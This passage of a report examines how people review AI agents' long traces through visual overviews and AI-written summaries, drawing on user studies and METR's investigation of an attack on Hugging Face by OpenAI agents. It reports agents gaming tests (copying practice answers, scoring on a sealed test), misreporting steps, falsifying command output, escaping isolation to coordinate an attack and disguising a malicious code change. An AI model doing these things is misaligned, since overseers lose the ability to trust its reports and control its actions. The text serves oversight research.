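However, the quiz only asked people to look up information, and it included guidance on where to find it. The researchers reasonably gave this help so that unfamiliarity with either program would not distort the comparison, but it removed the need to decide where to look, which is the step an overview is supposed to help with. The 38% time saving applied earlier to a hypothetical reviewer therefore comes from people answering set questions, and it may be smaller for someone who has to judge a whole record.

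### Atlas

For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 researchers and engineers who give AI agents long tasks. The table shows how long the interviewees said they needed to make sense of a run.

| Time to make sense of a run | Interviewees |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes to 1 hour | 2 |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 1 |
| 1 to 2 hours | 5 |
| 1 to 3 hours | 1 |
| 2 hours or more | 3 |

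Review time did not grow in proportion to the length of the run. Two people whose agents sometimes worked for over 19 hours reported spending at least two hours on a review, while another spent 30 minutes to an hour reviewing runs of 5 to 30 minutes. Reviewing a short run can therefore take longer than the run itself.

Atlas draws the run as a tree with the research goal at its root. The branches show directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out. A second view arranges the run's papers, hypotheses and experiments as a list, table, timeline, cluster map, connection graph or two-axis plot. Each result links back to the decision behind it.

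When the reviewer zooms out, Atlas groups neighbouring ruled-out directions into a single tile to keep the tree readable. This hides less than a threshold that removes rare paths, because the tile shows that something is there. But the reviewer has to zoom in to learn what the agent rejected and why. The runs in the study had six ruled-out directions on average.

In the study, 14 researchers each reviewed two agent runs on topics of their own, one with Atlas and one with a chat panel and a document viewer. The agent had worked for 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 items per run, and participants had 20 minutes for each review. They rated Atlas higher for understanding what the agent had decided and why, with a median of 6.0 compared with 3.8. Median workload was 8.8 on a 20-point scale with Atlas and 12.0 without it, and 13 of the 14 reported a lower workload with Atlas.

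The chat panel also contained the rejected and postponed directions, but people had trouble finding them in the long text. Eight participants used the directions they saw in Atlas as a list of ideas for further work. Atlas's layout therefore seems to have made existing information easier to use, at least in the participants' judgment.

Suh and colleagues did not measure whether people understood the runs correctly, and they state that their results don't establish that verification became more accurate. Participants reviewed runs on different topics, so there was no common set of right answers. They also all had the same time limit, so the study couldn't show whether Atlas made reviews faster. The sleep-staging experiment showed that ratings alone are weak evidence of accuracy or speed.

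Six participants then used Atlas in their own research for about a week. One read the chat's summary and concluded that an experiment had run successfully, then saw in the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended data. The overview helped this participant find a real fault, but we can't tell from a single case how many other faults people missed. Most of the six stayed in the chat and did not discover the different arrangements of results on their own, and one was unsure how Atlas had formed its clusters.

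Suh and colleagues also describe an expert evaluation of another tool, Graph of Trace, which draws a scientific agent's steps as a network. The evaluation suggested that the network was easier to interpret and use than raw logs, but again this does not show whether it helps people find more faults.

### Known questions and unexpected faults

The people Suh and colleagues interviewed had found serious errors in their agents' work, but rarely by looking for them. One discovered by accident that the agent had limited a sample to 20 cases instead of 2,000. Another traced an invalid experiment to one wrong line of code, but only because he knew the field well enough to suspect the result. A third had checked that the agent followed the plan, and later found a mistake in how it carried the plan out.

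Each of these faults would have been easy to find with the right question. Someone who asked how large the sample was could probably have found the answer in a minute or two, or sooner with a good viewer. But a trace contains thousands of details that could be wrong, and nobody has time to check them all. Answering even the 15 questions in the AgentGUI study would take about 22 minutes at 90 seconds each, and the runs lasted only 19 to 40 minutes.

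The traces in that study could have been used to test whether people notice the unexpected. In one run, the agent had been told to write general instructions for answering medical questions. It violated that requirement by copying the answers to the practice questions into them, then scored 100% on those questions and 42% on the real test. In another run, the agent scored itself twice on a test that was meant to stay sealed. Zhao and colleagues did not report measuring whether participants noticed either problem unprompted. Only two people read each run in each program, so even asking participants directly would have provided little evidence.

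In a suitable test, people would see a mix of faulty and normal traces and say only whether anything is wrong, and researchers would count both hits and false alarms. The test should include faults that the overview's designer didn't have in mind. Fast lookups become valuable once someone has found a new kind of fault, because a reviewer can then add a question about it to a checklist or search for it in every run. If the company in the invented example learned about the deleted tests, a search for "delete test" would find all three runs in seconds.

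An overview could help with the first discovery if it showed how a run differs from what the reviewer expects. If run time depends mainly on the number of cases, an experiment on 20 cases should take about a hundredth as long as one on 2,000. On a timeline, a bar expected to span an hour would end after about 36 seconds. To notice this, the reviewer would have to know roughly how long the experiment should take, or see a typical run drawn next to it.

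## Can a reviewer judge an AI agent's work from a summary?

AgentGUI and Atlas rearrange an AI agent's trace, but the reviewer still has to read it. A language model can instead summarize what the agent did. Summaries let a few people cover far more activity than they could read, which helps them decide where to look. It is much less clear that people can tell from a summary whether the work is right. In a controlled study of 12 people, a structured summary did not change how many wrong answers they caught, but it seemed to make them more confident about the ones they missed.

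### How a long trace becomes a summary

A single transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), according to *Analyzing long agent transcripts (Docent)*. A model can only process a limited amount of text at once, so software splits longer transcripts into parts. The model summarizes each part and then summarizes the summaries.

Suppose an agent's trace has 2 million tokens. The software splits it into 40 parts of 50,000 tokens, and a model summarizes each part in 500. The 40 summaries total 20,000 tokens, which fit into one request, and the model condenses them into a final page of 500 tokens, one 4,000th the length of the trace. A fault appears on that page only if both steps keep it. If each step keeps the fault 90% of the time, it reaches the page 81% of the time, and a third step would lower that to 73%.

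Splitting also separates related events. If a test fails in part 11 and the agent deletes it in part 12, a model that sees only part 12 may describe the deletion as routine tidying. Overlapping the parts reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the two events may be farther apart than the overlap.

Anthropic built a system of this kind when it enabled its model Claude to operate a computer in October 2024. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system looks for misuse. A model first reduces each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, to a few hundred tokens that record what the user wanted and what happened in the real world. It then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and reports on the overall pattern. Only this second summary can show whether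 a click on a button is part of an ordinary website test or one of thousands made by a click farm to defraud advertisers.

The model also assigns each report a harm tier, which determines what people review. Its instructions are to flag a list of particular harms and anything else that is plainly harmful. For example, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which were not on the list.

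Docent, a tool from the research organization Transluce, helps users answer a question about a whole collection of runs. The example in Transluce's *Analysis Plans* is whether an agent tried to open files that don't exist. A model reads each transcript separately and describes any such attempts, then another step groups the descriptions by cause. According to Transluce's *Docent Agent*, the model can keep dividing the groups until each describes a problem specific enough for a developer to fix, then write a report that cites the runs behind each claim. Users can also turn a vague idea such as "cheating" into a detailed procedure that a model uses to score every run. CAISI, the US government's AI standards centre, reports in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* that it has built and used AI tools to find cheating in its tests of agents.

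The reviewer's question determines what the summary includes. A summary of file errors is useful to someone fixing file errors, but it would show no problem in a run where the agent deleted a failing test. Broader questions help, although one of Transluce's own sample requests is for "prevalent" failures, which could lead the model to omit rare ones.

### Five ways to lose a fault

A summary can fail to show a fault in at least five ways. The examples below come from three sources. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues studied people who checked a web-browsing agent's work (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory for the research institute Data & Society (*The Oversight Fallacy*, 2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging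 Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

| Loss | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | An AI analyst described a change to a company's code without making clear that it was malicious and disguised | METR |
| Invention | An AI analyst reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist | METR |
| Overgeneralization | An agent measured one fruit fly and reported the result as the average for the group | Passi and Singh |
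| Failed step reported as done | An agent's log listed three items added to a shopping cart that contained two | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues |
| Step never taken | An agent looking for all the tuna appetizers on a website did not scroll down to the appetizer section | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues |

A reviewer can find omissions and inventions in a summary by comparing it with the trace. The comparison won't reveal the missing cart item, because the summary and the trace agree. If the agent never looked at the appetizer section, the trace has no entry about it, so the reviewer has to know already that the section mattered.

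In a study by Sumers and colleagues, members of Anthropic's safeguards team compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries of computer-use logs with the original interactions. They rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough. At those rates, a report based on 300 summaries would include about 12 with serious inaccuracies and six with serious gaps. The team did not report separate rates for the five kinds of loss. It also compared each summary only with the log, so a summary that repeated an agent's false claim would have counted as accurate.

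When harmful interactions are rare, these averages also barely reflect how well the model summarizes them. Anthropic's sample included attacks that the company's own testers staged, but a fair test would report the rate for harmful interactions separately.

These figures are from February 2025. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes on the same logs, but they also have to summarize much longer ones. METR's examples of omission and invention involved GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model.

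### Checking an agent's answers

The most important mistakes are those that remain after a person checks the work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft program that shows each action a web-browsing agent takes, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots and a final answer. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, people gave the agent three tasks at the same time and could correct it along the way. Together they failed in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to list tuna appetizers, and 10 of 12 attempts to calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed the estimate, but none reached the right answer. Many participants found the trace too long and repetitive.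 One saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

The second study tested three shorter displays on finished runs. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A cited-text display explained the answer in a paragraph with links to evidence. The third display listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements for the answer, with a tick beside each requirement met. The researchers wrote all three by hand and highlighted the relevant parts of the screenshots. People could also open the full trace.

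| | Flowchart | Cited text | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Right answers judged correctly | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per answer | 391 s | 390 s | 525 s |
| Correct judgments per hour | 5.3 | 5.8 | 5.3 |

The last row is calculated from each display's overall accuracy and average time. People caught the most wrong answers with the list, but they took so much longer that they made no more correct judgments per hour than with the flowchart. The times include thinking aloud, so they are longer than a review would normally take.

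The comparison is also weak evidence that the list is better. Each display came with its own three tasks, so the tasks for the list may have been easier. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23. For some tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct judgment.

Participants' explanations suggest why a flowchart might hide mistakes. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's steps seemed reasonable. A flowchart can show sensible steps, such as searching for a museum, opening its price page and adding up the tickets, without showing that the agent read the wrong price. One participant said that only the list showed what the agent had been unable to find. But several found the list hard to relate to the agent's actions, and people using it went back to the full trace eight times, compared with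 four for the flowchart and two for the cited text. Some of the list's advantage may therefore have come from reading the trace.

### The controlled comparison

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the list with the trace. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reviewer to the relevant text and screenshot. Green ticks marked requirements the agent had met, red crosses marked those it had contradicted, and yellow question marks marked those it could not confirm. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per answer.

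The last column of the table gives the standardized difference, Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between the averages divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface | g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per answer | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
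| Time on errors found | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence, out of 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence in missed errors | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that people found errors faster with the new interface, but the interval for that result includes zero, so the interface may have made no difference or slowed people down a little. Only the interval for confidence in missed errors excludes zero, and barely. The calculation for missed errors also treats several judgments by the same person as if they came from different people, which probably understates the uncertainty.

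The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, a hit rate of 54%. Accuracy differed only because people wrongly rejected two right answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface. Effective monitoring throughput therefore rose from about 15.5 to 16.3 answers an hour at the same hit rate, but this 5% gain could easily be due to chance.

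The new interface's effect on confidence may matter more. With the ordinary trace, people were more confident when they accepted a right answer (5.0) than when they accepted a wrong one (3.6). A manager could have used this difference to choose which accepted answers to check again. With the new interface, the two figures were 4.7 and 4.8, so confidence no longer indicated which answers were right. There were only 11 missed errors in each condition, so this needs a larger test.

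Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the ticks may have contributed to this. A column of green ticks looks like the result of an independent check, but the researchers based the ticks on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported in its trace that it had met a requirement, the requirement still got a tick. They did this because an automatic summarizer would often have no better information.

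Many participants used the web to do the task themselves, which may have made the two interfaces perform more alike. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life. Someone who relies on the summary alone would probably catch fewer wrong answers, especially if the agent is usually right and she has learned to expect that.

Some judgments also had no fixed answer. In the first study, one person considered five of six recipes good enough, and others changed what they wanted after seeing the first results. A summarizer can't list requirements that the user hasn't decided on yet.

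### A right answer from a wrong method

In Grunde-McLaughlin's tasks, a correct answer was enough. Scientists also need to know that the method was sound, because they have to trust the next result too. Passi and Singh observed a laboratory that was testing whether coding agents could do ordinary research tasks in a way that scientists would accept.

One task used videos of fruit flies near a light that turned on and off. The agent had to compare the flies' speed with the light on and off by averaging the speed of each fly and then averaging across flies. Instead, it used one fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the test's tolerance and the agent would have passed. Ryo, the lead researcher, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong." The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed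 how the agent had worked.

A summary could easily have hidden this, because "compared average speeds with the light on and off" sounds like what the scientists asked for. A list of requirements would have helped only if it had included "average each fly separately." The scientists debated how much of the method to put in the agent's instructions. Detailed instructions would give a reviewer more to check against, but writing them takes time and does part of the agent's work for it.

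Another task was to label the moments when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. Ryo checked the analysis with a plot of the left and right legs. The legs alternate when a fly walks, so the two lines should move in opposite directions. Like an ecological interface, the plot shows a constraint that a serious error would break, and Ryo could check it in seconds without reading the code.

But some errors leave the plot looking normal. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code runs without errors and the plot still shows the legs alternating, so a reviewer would have to compare some labels with the video to find the mistake.

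Reading everything AI agents write is rarely practical, even for simple work. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two of the US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer would need 29 minutes to read them, probably longer than it would take to look up the answer.

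Passi and Singh argue that companies often make users responsible for an agent's mistakes without giving them the time, training or authority to catch those mistakes. A summary can make this worse. If a reviewer approves 100 summaries a day, the records will show that a person checked each run, even though the reviewer had time to check a few at most.

### Reading 70,000 messages

Investigators had to rely on summaries after the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. OpenAI had been running hacking tests with tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done and why.

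The three investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. Reading the roughly 63,000 messages at ten seconds each would have taken 175 hours, or 22 eight-hour days, and the investigators had 18 such days between them. Even if each transcript were one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take more than 30 years of full-time work.

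METR therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed other agents. The agents looked for patterns and selected a small number of passages for the investigators to check. This work used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The investigators also used a classifier to sort messages by topic and chart how the agents' activity changed over time. The classifier was poor at distinguishing attempts to trick the scoring program from attempts to tamper with logs, so they merged those two categories.

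The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings, so nobody could fully check the summaries either. The investigators often needed a lot of surrounding context to check a message. They found some errors only after some time, including an analyst's omission of a large amount of data from a draft chart, and they expect that others remain.

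METR believes that a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes, but that the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI. Both claims are plausible. Summaries let three people investigate an event they could not have read about in full, but the error rate is unknown.

OpenAI also investigated the attack. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its main findings, and that METR and Redwood's assessment informed its analysis. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were fully independent.

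### Links to the evidence

The most common remedy is to link each statement in a summary to its source. Passi and Singh recommend letting users click on part of an agent's output to see the steps behind it, and both Docent and Anthropic's system cite the runs or interactions that support their reports. Links make invented claims easier to catch because the reviewer can check them against the source. They also reduce searching. One participant in the controlled study struggled to find a small detail on a crowded screenshot when using the ordinary trace, and appreciated the new interface's highlights.

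However, if a summary leaves out a fault, the reviewer has no statement about it to click on. The new interface had links throughout, and people still missed 11 of 24 wrong answers. In the second study, some people accepted a wrong answer because it came with evidence, and several didn't open all the screenshots when a claim had more than one.

A summary written in several steps can also lose its links to the original runs. In Docent, each step can cite only the material it receives directly, so a final step that receives only summaries can cite those summaries but not the original runs. A designer can avoid this by passing the original excerpts along with the summaries. A summary could also list the searches that found nothing and the pages the agent did not open, which would give the reviewer some chance of noticing what is missing.

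### Random full reads

A summary's links lead to evidence that the summarizer selected. Reading a random sample avoids that selection. Anthropic's reviewers read both the interactions a summary cited and a random sample of others, but only when the summary suggested misuse. Users whose summaries look harmless need random checks too, just as unmarked records do.

A random sample also revealed a major gap in METR's evidence. On their second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. They sampled 100 messages at random, found that 15 concerned Hugging Face, and could trace only three of those 15 to agents in the set. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six, and a larger check indicated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, and METR estimated that the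 agents in it had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Even an accurate summary of the first set would have left out what the other agents did.

This worked with a small sample because the gap was so large. Rare faults take much more reading. If a share p of runs contains a certain fault, the chance of finding at least one in n random runs is

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault occurs in 1% of runs, a reviewer needs to read 299 randomly chosen runs to have a 95% chance of finding an example, assuming she always recognizes the fault. At half an hour per run, that takes about 150 hours. Reading random runs is therefore better for estimating how reliable the summaries are than for catching individual faults.

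### A second summarizer

A second model can summarize the same trace, and a person can read the parts where the two accounts disagree. How much this helps depends on whether the models miss the same things. If each misses a fault with probability m, and the correlation between their misses is r, then

chance that both miss it = m² + r × m(1 − m)

If two summaries each miss 20% of faults (m = 0.2) and their misses are uncorrelated, 4% of faults are missed by both. With a correlation of 0.5, that rises to 12%. With a correlation of 1, both summaries miss the same 20%, so the second adds nothing.

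METR's experience suggests that errors in two summaries can be highly correlated when both come from the same model. One agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with an innocent-looking description. The first AI analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked another analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents had approved the change. Anyone who treated the analysts' agreement as confirmation would have been further from the truth. Using a different company's model, or telling the second analyst to look for evidence against the first account, might lower the correlation, but this example doesn't show by how much.

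### Summaries by someone else

Passi and Singh argue that an agent should not audit its own work, because its explanations can be incomplete, wrong or deceptive in ways that are hard to detect. METR could only partly follow this advice, because GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did most of its reading, also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. An internal OpenAI model accounted for about 95%. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators found no case of it lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

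Having a separate author write the summary removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but doesn't help if that author relies on the agent's account. The researchers who prepared the displays in the Magentic-UI studies had no reason to protect the agent, and they still passed on its false claims because they followed its trace.

The transcript behind a summary may itself be false. METR estimates that agents deliberately falsified recorded command output in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot, but a more skilful forgery would mislead every summarizer that trusted the transcript.

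The summarizer therefore needs records that the agent can't write or change, such as a website's own order history or a log kept on another computer. It can then compare the agent's report with what happened, as an operator compares the flow into a tank with the flow out. For the pizza order, opening the cart would have been enough to check the agent's report.
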